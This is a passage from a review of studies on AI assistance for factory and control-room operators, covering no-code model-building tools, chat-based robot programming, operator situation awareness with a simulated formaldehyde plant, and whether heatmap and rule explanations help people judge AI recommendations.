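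One of the reported failures would matter in a factory. A user asked for three specific changes to the training images: a small rotation, a shift in colour and some added noise. The software applied the rotation but used a generic scheme for the rest. To notice this, the user would have to read the program the tool had written, which the tool is meant to make unnecessary.

Detjen and colleagues' study is more informative because it tested knowledge of methods separately from enjoyment. Its 18 participants were mostly students in technical subjects and averaged a year and a half of machine-learning experience. In the first part, they planned a model to predict strokes from patient records that the researchers had filled with traps. One column recorded survival three months after a stroke and was blank for everyone who had not had one. A model that used this column could score almost perfectly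 in testing but would be useless for predicting strokes.

Participants first made a plan with any help they liked, including ChatGPT, then revised it with mlguide, a guidance tool that ranks suitable methods using published evidence. Their average score for choosing and ordering the right steps rose from 5.7 to 7.8. Their answers to questions about specific choices, such as how to split the data or which measure of accuracy to use, did not improve significantly. An operator with the same gap in knowledge might remember to test an inspection model but still put photos of the same housing in both the training set and the test set.

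Some of the improvement in the plans may have come from participants looking at them a second time, because everyone used mlguide last. More experienced participants improved more, so the tool may be least helpful to the people who need it most. Participants still liked it, giving an average of 5.7 out of 7 when asked whether they would use it in their work.

In the second part, the same people did a simple task in a visual no-code tool and in a programming notebook with its AI assistance switched off. They found the no-code tool more stimulating (1.28 against 0.16 on a scale from −3 to 3), but not significantly less work, and were similarly willing to use the two. The no-code tool makes users split the data before they do anything else to it, which is a sensible protection against one kind of leakage. But Detjen and colleagues measured only opinions in this part, so they can't say how many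 mistakes it prevented.

The nearest example to factory inspection is a tool in *Lowering the Barrier to AI-Driven Inspection* (2026) that lets materials experts label images and train a defect detector without programming. With just 20 labelled images of 3D-printed tungsten, it found tiny cracks better than a conventional image-processing method did, and the result held across ten training runs. The evaluation covers accuracy with well-labelled images and a comparison of features with other tools, but not how well a newcomer would label images. There seems to be no published test that measured how many defects a no-code inspection model missed after line operators set it up.

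### Programming a robot by chat

For robot programming, there is at least a measurement of safety. *RoboCritics* reports a test with 18 people aged 19 to 68, recruited through a university mailing list. After a ten-minute tutorial, they had ten minutes for each of three tasks. They described what they wanted, and GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, wrote the robot program. Half of them could also run the tool's five automatic checks and press a button to have the model fix any problem found.

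The researchers scored each program from 0 to 10, giving two points for each check it passed cleanly and one for each that produced only a warning. People with access to the checks scored higher than those without on the first task (6.8 to 5.6) and the second (6.7 to 5.4). They also scored higher on the hardest task (5.6 to 3.9), but the results varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

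These scores somewhat favor the group that had the checks, because the programs were scored with the same five checks. They also don't measure whether the robot did its job, such as putting the right apple in the right box. Even with help, the average program lost more than three points, and a program loses that many only if at least two of the five checks flag a problem. A factory would have to fix these problems before anyone worked next to the robot.

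The two groups did not rate usability or workload significantly differently. The people whose programs had more safety problems apparently did not find the tool much worse, but with nine people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

In interviews, participants described using the checks in different ways. One admitted to "being kind of lazy" and pressing the fix button again whenever the last fix had not worked. Another wanted to finish the task before looking at the checks. Neither habit is surprising in someone with ten minutes to finish, and operators are often short of time too. Others preferred to type their own corrections. One of them complained that an automatic fix had left the robot stuck trying to avoid an object when the obvious solution was to go over it.

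### Tests with factory staff

In most tests on real factory sites, people use a system that someone else has set up. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (Bousdekis, Foosherian and colleagues, 2025) presents a voice assistant developed for a laboratory at the appliance maker Whirlpool, where staff test finished products before delivery. The assistant guides operators through the tests and answers questions such as how many orders with defects to expect tomorrow. AutoML builds the prediction models, but a data analyst chooses and configures the AutoML software. This division of labour avoids many of the difficulties described above, but it only works for firms that have a data analyst.

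Four operators and two supervisors took part in the final evaluation. On the System Usability Scale, two people gave scores above 80, two between 68 and 80, and two in the range the researchers class as "poor". Scores varied widely even among the three expert operators, from 65 to 92.5. Participants rated the voice interface higher, with everyone giving it 80 or more. All six gave their own performance the highest possible mark.

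Measurements of the system were more mixed. It understood what the user wanted in 95.3% of 402 conversational turns and misunderstood about 19. The better of the two initial models for predicting defect type was right about 84% of the time, but its F1 score was only 0.51 out of 1 when every defect type counted equally, however rare. So it did well on common defects and badly on at least some rare ones. Users said the predictions matched their experience, but that experience would tend to be mostly with common defects. Bousdekis and colleagues don't report what the operators did when a prediction was wrong.

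Their interviews produced practical criticisms that a usability score would miss. Operators had to stop what they were doing to handle the tablet, and preferred a headset paired with a large fixed screen. The assistant repeated long sentences and wrong words from quality checklists that had been written for paper. Users also worried that people who learned the job with the assistant would follow its suggestions passively and never be able to work without it.

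A more recent trial put a camera on a robot arm to inspect kitchen appliances on a working assembly line at a Silverline factory. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports almost perfect accuracy at detecting and tracking cooker hoods under stable lighting and with a fixed camera. Operators looked at the component 82% less often than in manual inspection. The paper treats this as a reduction in visual workload, which it probably is, but looking less often would also make them less likely to spot something the camera had missed. Operators' scores on a questionnaire about readiness for new technology were slightly lower with the AI system than with manual inspection (2.88 against 3.18).

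Tests of chat assistants for equipment can be even smaller. In the Oak Ridge test described in *Intelligent Manufacturing Support*, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, and the three participants only rated the answers. Their ratings give some idea of whether the answers looked right to people who knew the equipment, but they can't show whether an operator with a stopped machine would ask a clear question or recognise a bad answer.

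### Would operators do better or worse?

Hardly any participants in the tests of planning, programming and model-building were operators. Most were students, graduates or engineers, and some were AI specialists. Operators could do better in some ways. Someone who has made composite parts for years may see at once that a plan is impossible, whatever the software displays. A planner who uses an optimiser every day will also soon learn to press the button, whereas the participants had minutes or at most a couple of hours to get used to a tool.

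There are also reasons to expect worse results in a plant than in a laboratory. Operators have other work to do and may have a supervisor pressing them to restart the line. Many set-up tasks are also rare, so someone who sets up an inspection model for a new product twice a year is nearly a beginner each time. Knowledge of the material helps only if people check the result. Brillowski and colleagues' participants rated their knowledge of composites fairly highly and still let nine faulty plans through.

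Nobody knows how much harm such mistakes would do, because none of the set-up tests counted scrapped parts, stopped lines or damaged machines. A faulty plan does no damage in a study, but in a factory it could lead the firm to buy the wrong equipment if no colleague caught it first.

The samples are also too small to detect anything but very large differences in error rates. Suppose people make a serious mistake in 15% of set-ups with one design and 5% with another, a difference that plant managers would care about. A study would need about 140 people using each design to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but the largest test described here had 29 participants.

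## Do operators pay less attention when a tool tells them what to do?

They may pay less attention. In a simulated chemical plant, people with an AI tool reacted to faults faster than people without one, but did worse on questions about what was happening. However, the two groups did not get the same questions, so part of the difference in scores may come from the test.

The questions were about situation awareness, which is knowing the current state of a process, what it means and what will happen next. An operator with good awareness sees that the pressure in a tank is falling, works out that the gas supply has failed, and has a rough idea of how long the tank will stay safe. An operator can enter the right setting without knowing any of this.

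### The formaldehyde plant

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, had 48 volunteers run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering with no experience as control-room operators. All of them could read the procedures on a screen. For 25 of them, an AI tool also named the fault and proposed actions and settings in a box on that screen.

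After up to an hour of training, each person handled three faults, with 15 to 18 minutes for each:

- **Scenario 1:** The automatic control of the nitrogen that maintains the pressure in a methanol tank fails.
- **Scenario 2:** The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and turn down a pump in the meantime.
- **Scenario 3:** Part of the cooling system fails, and only a worker out in the plant can repair it. Until then the operator has to stop the reactor overheating, while many other alarms go off.

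The tool combined a probability model of the plant with software trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a score for each result). In scenario 1 it worked like this:

1. The nitrogen flow drops well below its usual 3.9 to 4 m³ per hour, although the control is on "auto". The pump keeps drawing methanol out of the tank, so the pressure falls.
2. The model detects that "auto" and a low flow do not fit together. It tests whether a fault would explain both, and finds that a control valve failure would.
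3. It predicts the state of the tank for each of the next ten minutes under different actions, and weighs the possible accidents by their probability and cost. A tank explosion, for example, counts as about $1 million. The best option is to switch to manual and set the flow between 4 and 7 m³ per hour.
4. The reinforcement-learning software picks an exact value, 5.6. If it had picked a value outside the range, the tool would have ignored it.
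5. The screen shows the fault, its possible consequences and the recommended actions.

Step 2 calculates the conflict between two readings *a* and *b* as log[P(*a*)P(*b*) / P(*a* and *b*)]. A positive value means that the readings occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. For example, if the control is on "auto" 90% of the time and the flow is low 5% of the time, the two would coincide 4.5% of the time if they were unrelated. If the model gives the combination a probability of only 0.1%, the ratio is 45 and its logarithm is positive, so the model flags a conflict.

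Now suppose that the probability of a valve failure is 0.1% and the probability of all three together is 0.09%. If they were unrelated, they would occur together only 0.0045% of the time. The ratio is now 0.05 and its logarithm is negative, so a valve failure resolves the conflict. Without the tool, an operator has to look at the readings and work out this comparison themselves.

### Faster, but not in the hardest scenario

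Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the times of 21 people from each group.

| | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: time to switch to manual | 276 s | 107 s | Yes |
| Scenario 1: time to set the right nitrogen flow | 339 s | 259 s | No (p = 0.07) |
| Scenario 2: time to switch to manual | 267 s | 63 s | Yes |
| Scenario 2: time to switch to the backup | 361 s | 155 s | Yes |
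| Scenario 3: time to switch to manual | 190 s | 117 s | No (p = 0.14) |
| Scenario 3: time before losing control of the temperature | 788 s | 680 s | No (p = 0.08) |

*Managing the unexpected*, a follow-up by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), explains that the last row shows a survival time in scenario 3, where operators were supposed to last 1,080 seconds. The 2024 paper calls it a response time, which makes the shorter figure look better. If the difference is real, the people with the AI did worse.

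Scenario 3 was the hardest, but it also came last. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu and colleagues' full description of the design, reports that all participants did the scenarios in the same order. Tiredness may therefore have contributed to the poor results, although participants had also had more practice by then.

The 2025 follow-up covers 92 participants in four groups. The first had paper procedures and single-colour alarms. The second had alarms colour-coded by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had the AI as well. Adding the AI to on-screen procedures made people faster in scenarios 1 and 2, but did not significantly change how many failed in any scenario. Nearly everyone succeeded in scenario 1, so there was little room for improvement there.

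Amazu and colleagues suggest that paper procedures with prioritised alarms may work best in very complex situations, but this conclusion depends on which statistical model they use. One model estimates a 52% chance of success in scenario 3 for the group that used them and 31% for the AI group, while the other estimates 38% and 45%.

### What participants knew about the plant

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. In the situation present assessment method (SPAM), an observer asks questions while the simulation keeps running. In the situation awareness rating technique (SART), people rate ten things after each scenario, such as how complex it was and how much attention they had to spare. A third method, SAGAT, freezes the simulation and hides the screens before the questions. This interrupts the work, but people don't have to answer while dealing with an alarm.

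People with the AI scored significantly lower on the questions asked during the task, both overall and for monitoring and intervention. Their planning scores were also lower, but not significantly. None of the ten items rated after the task differed significantly. One explanation is that people don't know what they have missed, so they cannot report it in a self-rating.

But people with and without the AI got different questions, which Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) list in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. The first question for people without the AI was which alarm they should verify first, and why, while people with the AI were asked what the AI system was about. Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion immediately, so they could have failed this question even if they understood the plant. Many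 participants got their first question around the sixth minute, but people with the AI got it as early as the second, when they had less time to look around.

Later analyses don't settle the question. When Amazu and colleagues looked for predictors of failure in 2025, self-ratings of awareness were a strong one, but their method did not select the score from the questions asked during the task. The self-ratings may be the better measure, or people who had just lost control of a reactor may have rated their awareness lower because they knew the task had gone badly.

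The simulator's logs do not suggest that people with the AI stopped looking at the plant. They opened about as many detailed displays of its sections as people with only on-screen procedures. (This is not necessarily a good sign, since opening displays that the task does not require may mean that someone is lost.)

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), from the same project, reports the opposite result, that the AI increased situation awareness among 47 participants in the same simulated plant. Together, these papers give some reason to expect that a tool like this lowers awareness, but the evidence is weak.

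Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that overreliance on the tool could explain the lower scores. The observers' notes only partly support this. Many participants preferred the written procedures to the AI, and some used the AI only when they were short of time. Others tried to follow both at once, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the AI. The scenarios also did not include deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment could not measure overreliance.

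### Why faster work can mean less understanding

The written procedure for low tank pressure has two steps for finding the cause, two for acting and two for checking the result. The AI's version is shorter because it focuses on the actions. Some of the time it saves is time the operator would have spent finding the cause, and so understanding the fault.

The same could happen with machine settings. An operator who tunes a 3D printer by hand finds out at what speed the prints start to fail. One who accepts a recommended speed gets a good print sooner, but doesn't learn how close that speed is to the limit.

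Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) explain the problem similarly in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. A recommender collects and interprets the information, leaving the person only the final decision. They tested a remedy on lay people, who decided online whether to land a probe on Mars. In the second of two experiments, 90 people made ten decisions each with scripted "AI" advice that was right 60% of the time. Because the advice was scripted, progress in AI since 2023 does not affect the result. Participants who first saw the positions of satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry followed wrong advice significantly less often than those who never saw this information, but they also found the task more demanding.

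The experiment by Srivastava and colleagues did not test whether showing the situation before the recommendation works better than showing it afterwards, because the comparison group never saw the situation at all. The AI's advice was wrong only in certain weather, which that group could not see. The result therefore shows that people need relevant information to catch an error, though Srivastava and colleagues present it as a benefit of showing the situation first.

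A lack of understanding does little harm while the tool is right. But suppose the nitrogen flow is normal and the flow meter is broken. The tool might infer a valve failure and recommend more nitrogen, which would raise the pressure in a tank where it was already normal. An operator who had been watching the pressure would know it had never fallen and would suspect the meter, while one who had read only the recommendation would have to diagnose the problem from scratch as the pressure rose.

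Some faults are also outside the tool's scope. Its model for scenarios 1 and 2 covers the tank, and a smaller one covers the parts of the plant involved in scenario 3, because modelling the whole plant this way would take too long. Amazu and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that when automation fails, operators it had left with little to do suddenly become essential.

### Complacency and loss of skill

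Complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. It can develop even in a conscientious operator. Suppose a tool makes five recommendations per shift and one in 200 is wrong. That is one error every 40 shifts, or about eight weeks of full-time work. An operator who checks every recommendation will usually find nothing wrong, and has other work to do. Checking less often is a natural response, but it makes the operator more likely to miss an error.

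Loss of skill is a separate problem from inattention. Someone who has let a tool diagnose faults for two years may watch the screens closely and still not remember how to find a failed valve. The formaldehyde experiment lasted about two hours, too short to reveal either complacency or loss of skill. It may also understate how hard long-term users would find working without the tool, because the people who took 276 seconds to switch to manual had practised with the written procedures that same day.

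New workers may never learn the skill. Users of the voice assistant in Whirlpool's test laboratory raised this concern in 2025, but the trial did not test for it. A proper test would give operators faults to handle without the tool, before they start using it and again after several months. It would also need a comparison group that never had the tool, because people get worse at handling rare faults anyway if they don't practise.

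### Could a tool free attention or teach novices?

A tool can plausibly improve awareness. An operator facing a flood of alarms may spend most of the time searching for the right procedure. If a tool finds it, the operator can watch the reactor instead. Abbas and colleagues recommend their tool for this situation, even for experienced operators, and for training junior ones.

Some of the evidence fits this. People with the AI reported less frustration, although their overall workload score did not differ significantly. Frustration was one of six workload scales, and if the scales are independent, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one significant result even if the tool made no difference. Fewer alarms went off in scenarios 1 and 2 when people had the AI, probably because they dealt with the fault sooner.

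*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) also found that during critical alarms, people with the AI had pupils about 0.2 to 0.3 mm smaller than people without it. Pupils widen with mental effort, so the researchers interpret this as a lower mental load. But pupil size can't show whether people were less strained or were thinking less about the plant. Pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly between the 21 people with the AI and the 20 without it.

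The attention a tool frees up helps only if the operator directs it to the process. This should have helped most in scenario 3, which had the most alarms, but the AI brought no clear improvement there. None of the participants managed to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, although the supervisor in the simulation told them to.

The claim that these tools teach novices rests on studies of how people perform while using them. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which 32 graduate students used software to identify the right procedure for faults in a nuclear plant. The students made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time, and the researchers suggested using the software for training, but the study did not measure situation awareness. To show that a tool teaches, researchers would have to take it away and see whether people who trained with it do better than people who trained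 without it. The result probably depends on what the tool displays. A novice who sees that the flow is low although the control is on "auto" may learn to recognise a valve failure, but one who sees only a value to enter, such as "5.6", may just learn to copy it.

The project's researchers recommend limiting when operators use the AI's suggestions. Amazu and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on lessons from the experiment, advise against showing the suggestion immediately, so that operators use their own judgement first and open it if they need it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues would similarly keep the tool for moments when there is no time for the full procedure. This could preserve operators' skill and awareness, but the experiment did not test it, and it would give up some of the tool's clearest benefit, speed. Operators would also have to judge, before they know what is wrong, how much time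 they have.

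## Do explanations help operators tell good recommendations from bad ones?

Explanations sometimes help, and they seem to help most when people can quickly check them against something they can see. At a Siemens factory, people inspecting circuit boards made far fewer mistakes when an image overlay showed where the AI had detected a possible defect. But across many other tasks, explanations have improved people's accuracy very little on average, and in a simulated chocolate factory, misplaced highlights led people to reject correct verdicts.

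An explanation is information displayed with a recommendation about why the tool made it. It may be a chart, a rule, a few sentences, or a heatmap, which marks the areas of an image that most influenced the AI's decision. A useful explanation makes people more likely to follow correct recommendations and less likely to follow wrong ones. A merely persuasive explanation makes them more likely to follow both, which reduces underreliance but increases overreliance.

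### Heatmaps at a Siemens factory

The best evidence from factory workers is in Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In summer 2021, 48 people at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, each judged 200 photos of circuit boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component. They had nearly 14 years of work experience on average and knew the products well. The time pressure was mostly realistic, as they had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per photo.

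Everyone saw a photo of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that marked where the board differed from the 200 photos of good boards the AI had learned from.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
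| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Missed defects per 100 defective boards | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| Good boards rejected per 100 good boards | 4.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Average time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of defective boards that a person rejects and the share of good boards that they approve. It stops the 172 good boards from dominating the result. (The figures for rejected good boards follow from the balanced accuracy and the detection rate.)

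Overreliance fell from 13.6% to 3.1%, and underreliance from 6.5% to 1.4%. People with the heatmap were no slower.

However, the overreliance figures are based on very few AI errors. The AI's detection rate and balanced accuracy imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and flagging three good boards. The percentages also imply that 22 people saw only the score and 26 saw the heatmap, so the score-only group accepted about 15 of 110 wrong predictions and the heatmap group about 4 of 130. That is a real difference, but both groups saw the same five errors, and other errors might have been harder to spot.

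Most of the improvement came from people no longer rejecting correct predictions. Someone who saw only the score made about 13 mistakes in 200 boards. On average, fewer than one of these came from accepting a wrong prediction, and the other 12 or so came from overruling a correct one. With the heatmap, the total fell to about three. A likely reason is that a low score doesn't show an inspector where to look. An inspector who scans a crowded board for a few seconds and sees nothing wrong may decide that the AI has made a mistake. The heatmap shows them which component to compare with the reference photo.

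People who saw only the AI's score did worse than they would have done by following it every time. Those who also saw the heatmap did slightly better than the AI alone on balanced accuracy, and 19 of the 26 beat it individually, but they found no more defects than it did. Senoner and colleagues argue that firms should still keep a person in the process because dust or a change in lighting can cause wrong predictions however good the AI is. This is sensible, but the experiment did not include such conditions.

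Defects were also much more common in the experiment (14% of boards) than in normal production. If 1% of 10,000 boards were defective and inspectors behaved the same way, those with only the score would miss 18 defects and reject about 475 good boards, while those with the heatmap would miss 7 and reject about 40. But inspectors may well look less carefully when they expect 99 boards in 100 to be fine.

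Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with lay people recruited online. The heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points (7.7 for the factory staff) and the share of defects they found by 11.3 points (11.0 for the factory staff). These results suggest that comparing a marked area with a reference photo takes little experience, which is encouraging for new operators.

### Radiologists accepted more wrong predictions

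In a second experiment from the same paper, done online in 2024, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The heatmap also improved their balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but for a different reason.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory: underreliance | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Factory: overreliance | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Radiology: underreliance | 27.6% | 17.9% |
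| Radiology: overreliance | 42.3% | 49.2% |

Radiologists who saw the heatmap overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those who did not. They followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect if the heatmap only made the AI more convincing. The rise in overreliance could be due to chance, since the AI was again wrong on only five images and the paper gives no significance test for it. Still, the results showed no sign that heatmaps helped radiologists catch errors.

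The two tasks differ in how easily a person can check the answer by looking. Someone inspecting a circuit board can compare it with a reference photo to see whether a capacitor is missing, but a radiologist deciding whether a faint shadow is a lesion has no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison. A heatmap shows the radiologist where to look, but it may also make an ambiguous shadow seem more suspicious. Many factory inspections are more like reading X-rays, because inspectors often have to judge matters of degree, such as whether a scratch is deep enough to matter or a weld is too porous.

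### Misplaced highlights in a simulated chocolate factory

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, deliberately varied how good the heatmaps were, which the Siemens experiment did not do. They ran two experiments at the Dresden University of Technology, each with 30 mostly young people who had no particular experience of making chocolate. Participants looked at photos of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds per photo to decide whether one of the bars was faulty.

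Before each photo, a message announced whether the "AI" had found a fault. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers wrote the messages and placed the boxes themselves so they could control exactly how often each kind of error occurred. The faults in the first experiment ranged from easily visible air bubbles to hard-to-see fractures, while the second experiment used only fractures.

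Müller and colleagues describe the system as 70% reliable because they count a misplaced box as an error, but it was right about whether there was a fault 80% of the time. The table shows how often participants gave the wrong answer.

| What the AI did | Share of photos | Experiment 1: without box | Experiment 1: with box | Experiment 2: without box | Experiment 2: with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
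| Found the fault and marked it | 47% | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a real fault but marked a good bar | 10% | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault (no box) | 10% | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault where there was none | 10% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correctly found no fault (no box) | 23% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| All photos | 100% | 14.3% | 8.7% | 24.3% | 12.5% |

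Overall, the boxes cut the error rate by more than a third in the first experiment and by about half in the second, where they also reduced the average response time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. Nearly all of this benefit came from photos where the AI had found the fault and marked it correctly.

The harm came when the AI correctly reported a fault but the box was around a good bar. In the harder experiment, participants then gave the wrong answer 54.1% of the time, compared with 29.3% for equivalent photos without a box. The bad explanation caused underreliance because many participants checked the box, saw nothing wrong with the chocolate and decided that the AI had made a mistake.

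Eye tracking in the second experiment shows how this happened. When the box was misplaced, participants spent 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6 searching the rest of the mould, and looked at the real fault in 54% of photos instead of 75%. Few people skipped the search altogether, and how much they searched varied gradually from person to person.

Error rates were similar when the box was misplaced (54.1%) and when the AI passed a faulty mould and showed no box (50.9%). But a misplaced box spoils a correct verdict that would otherwise have helped. Müller and colleagues suggest teaching users that a correct decision can come with a wrong explanation, or reconsidering whether to display explanations where they are often misplaced.

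In the second experiment, correct boxes prevented about 31 mistakes per 100 photos in which the AI correctly reported a fault, and misplaced boxes caused about 25. On those figures, boxes would do more harm than good only if more than 55% of them were misplaced. The break-even point in the first experiment is similar, at 58%. People would probably stop paying attention to the boxes well before that many were misplaced.

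A factory should not rely on this average, though. If a tool places its boxes well for bubbles but badly for fractures, the overall benefit could be large even though inspectors miss more fractures than they would without boxes. If fractures are the defect customers complain about, the boxes may not be worth having.

The base rate also matters, because two thirds of the moulds in these experiments had a fault, so participants had good reason to expect one. AI has improved since 2023, which may well change how often people see a misplaced box.

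### What the person must be able to see

In the chocolate experiments, a false alarm looked identical to a correct verdict with a misplaced highlight. In both cases, the message reported a fault and the box was around a good bar. The correct answers were opposite, because there was a fault elsewhere when the highlight was misplaced and no fault when the alarm was false. Participants could distinguish the two cases only by searching the other 80 bars. The explanation could show them that the AI's output contained an error, but not whether the verdict was wrong or just the box.

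The two cases were equally common, so someone who always answered "no fault" after finding the box empty would have been wrong half the time. Participants did better by continuing to search. Even so, in the second experiment their average error rate across these two cases was about 30% with boxes and 19% without. For false alarms alone, participants answered faster with boxes (3.1 seconds instead of 4.1) but were not significantly more accurate.

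Missed faults are even harder to catch, because the tool draws a box only when it reports a fault. A mould the AI passes gets no box whether or not it is faulty, so the explanation can't reveal the error. A heatmap shown for every part, including those the AI approves, could do better, since a faint mark on an approved board might prompt a second look. This may be one reason the Siemens staff did so well on the AI's errors, but Senoner and colleagues do not report what the heatmaps showed on the two defective boards the AI missed.

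The person also needs something to compare the explanation with, such as a reference part, a drawing, a measurement or their own knowledge of the process. Checking must be quicker than redoing the whole job, or a busy operator won't do it. The circuit board task met both conditions because the reference photo was on the screen and the heatmap narrowed the search to one area.

Operators can rarely tell whether a recommended machine setting is good just by looking at it. They cannot see, for example, that a recommended melt temperature of 231 °C should be 224 °C. Before a trial run, they can only check the reason for the recommendation. If the screen shows that the tool has never tried a temperature above 225 °C with this plastic, an operator who knows the material can recognise a reason for caution without knowing how the model works. A bar chart showing temperature as the most important factor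 would be less useful, because it would look much the same whether 231 °C was a good choice or a bad one.

### Explaining machine settings

In the main experiment on explaining recommended settings, Chakraborty and colleagues asked 213 people online to operate a simulated egg cooker with six parameters, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. An optimiser recommended values, and participants adjusted them until the egg was perfectly soft-boiled or they had made five attempts. After each attempt, they learned whether the egg was under- or overcooked.

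Everyone cooked three eggs with only the recommended values, then three more with an explanation in one of three formats:

- a bar chart, with colours for which parameters to change and which to leave alone, and bars for how much a change would probably worsen the result;
- a rule, listing the parameters to change and a range for each;
- the same rule as a short text, which the language model GPT-4 had written and the researchers had checked.

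Participants cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without an explanation and 54% with one. The paper also gives average per-person success rates of 32% and 59%, which should match the overall percentages because everyone cooked three eggs in each part. The per-person improvement is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of study. Participants also reported less mental demand with an explanation.

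Practice could account for some of the gain, because participants always cooked the eggs with explanations second, after spending up to 15 attempts learning how the cooker responded. A group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown how much participants improve through practice alone.

The experiment did not test whether people can tell good recommendations from bad ones, because every recommendation included values that the researchers had deliberately set slightly wrong. Participants had to change at least one value before they could press "Cook". The explanations, however, were always correct. For an ostrich egg, the tool recommended a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8 and a yolk temperature of 63 °C, when the right values were 0.7 and 62 °C. The explanation gave ranges of 0.6 to 0.7 and 61 to 62 °C, which ruled out both recommended values, so it worked more as a correction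 than as a reason for the recommendation.

A factory tool with such accurate ranges would normally recommend a value inside them. The experiment is more relevant to operators who already know that a setting is not quite right and want to know what to change, which is common after a change of material. The result suggests that pointing them to the right parameters can help a lot.

The total score on a trust questionnaire also rose, from 58.6 to 61.2, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, and participants felt they understood both the recommendations and the machine better. They trusted the system more although its recommended values were still wrong, perhaps because they were now succeeding more often. Chakraborty and colleagues say they found no evidence of overreliance, noting that 44.3% of participants with successful results had tried values outside the suggested ranges. But none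 of the explanations were wrong, so the study could not have detected overreliance on them.

The three formats did about equally well, but the data are too weak to support Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that the format does not matter. With 71 people per format, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 15 percentage points in success rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. All three formats also carried much the same information. It's reasonable to conclude that the content matters more than whether it appears as a chart or a sentence, at least for six parameters and a few minutes' use. An operator wearing gloves, two metres from the screen, with 25 parameters to consider, might have stronger preferences.

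The interface by Rodemann and colleagues uses Shapley values to help people tell whether a proposed setting is a trial or a best setting. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a result fairly among the players who produced it. Here, they show how much each machine parameter contributed to the score that made the optimiser choose the proposal.

Suppose lower scores are better and the average score over all settings is 5.0. Using the proposed temperature alone lowers the score to 4.4, using the proposed pressure alone lowers it to 4.8, and using both lowers it to 3.6. Temperature contributes 0.6 if it is changed first and 1.2 if it is changed after pressure, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.9. Pressure contributes 0.2 if it is changed first and 0.8 if it is changed second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The two values add up to the total improvement of 1.4.

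The method can also divide each parameter's contribution between the predicted result and the uncertainty of that prediction. If uncertainty accounted for 0.8 of temperature's 0.9 contribution, the optimiser would be proposing this temperature mainly to reduce that uncertainty.

Rodemann and colleagues tested their interface only in simulation, without human users. They simulated the personalisation of an exosuit, a wearable device that supports the back during lifting, using preferences that 15 people had expressed in an earlier experiment. A second optimiser played the part of the human. It overruled a proposal when the relative importance of the two settings, calculated from Shapley values, differed from its own estimate by more than a factor of two. Together, the two optimisers found better settings on average than four alternatives for all 15 people, and significantly better ones for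 10 of them. One of the alternatives used the proposed values themselves instead of the Shapley values, so the explanation contained useful extra information.

But the simulated human always read the Shapley values correctly and had a consistent numerical estimate to compare them with. A real operator might know that temperature matters more than pressure, but not whether it matters twice or five times as much. Such explanations also describe the optimiser's model, which may be wrong or out of date.

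### How far the results generalise

Most research on explanations is less encouraging than the Siemens experiment. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options, such as "faulty" and "good". An AI prediction with an explanation improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the prediction alone. The second comparison covers 7,706 people and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16.

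If people with an AI prediction get 75% of their decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would raise this to 75.9%. On the same scale, the effect was about 1.0 at Siemens and about 0.5 for the radiologists.

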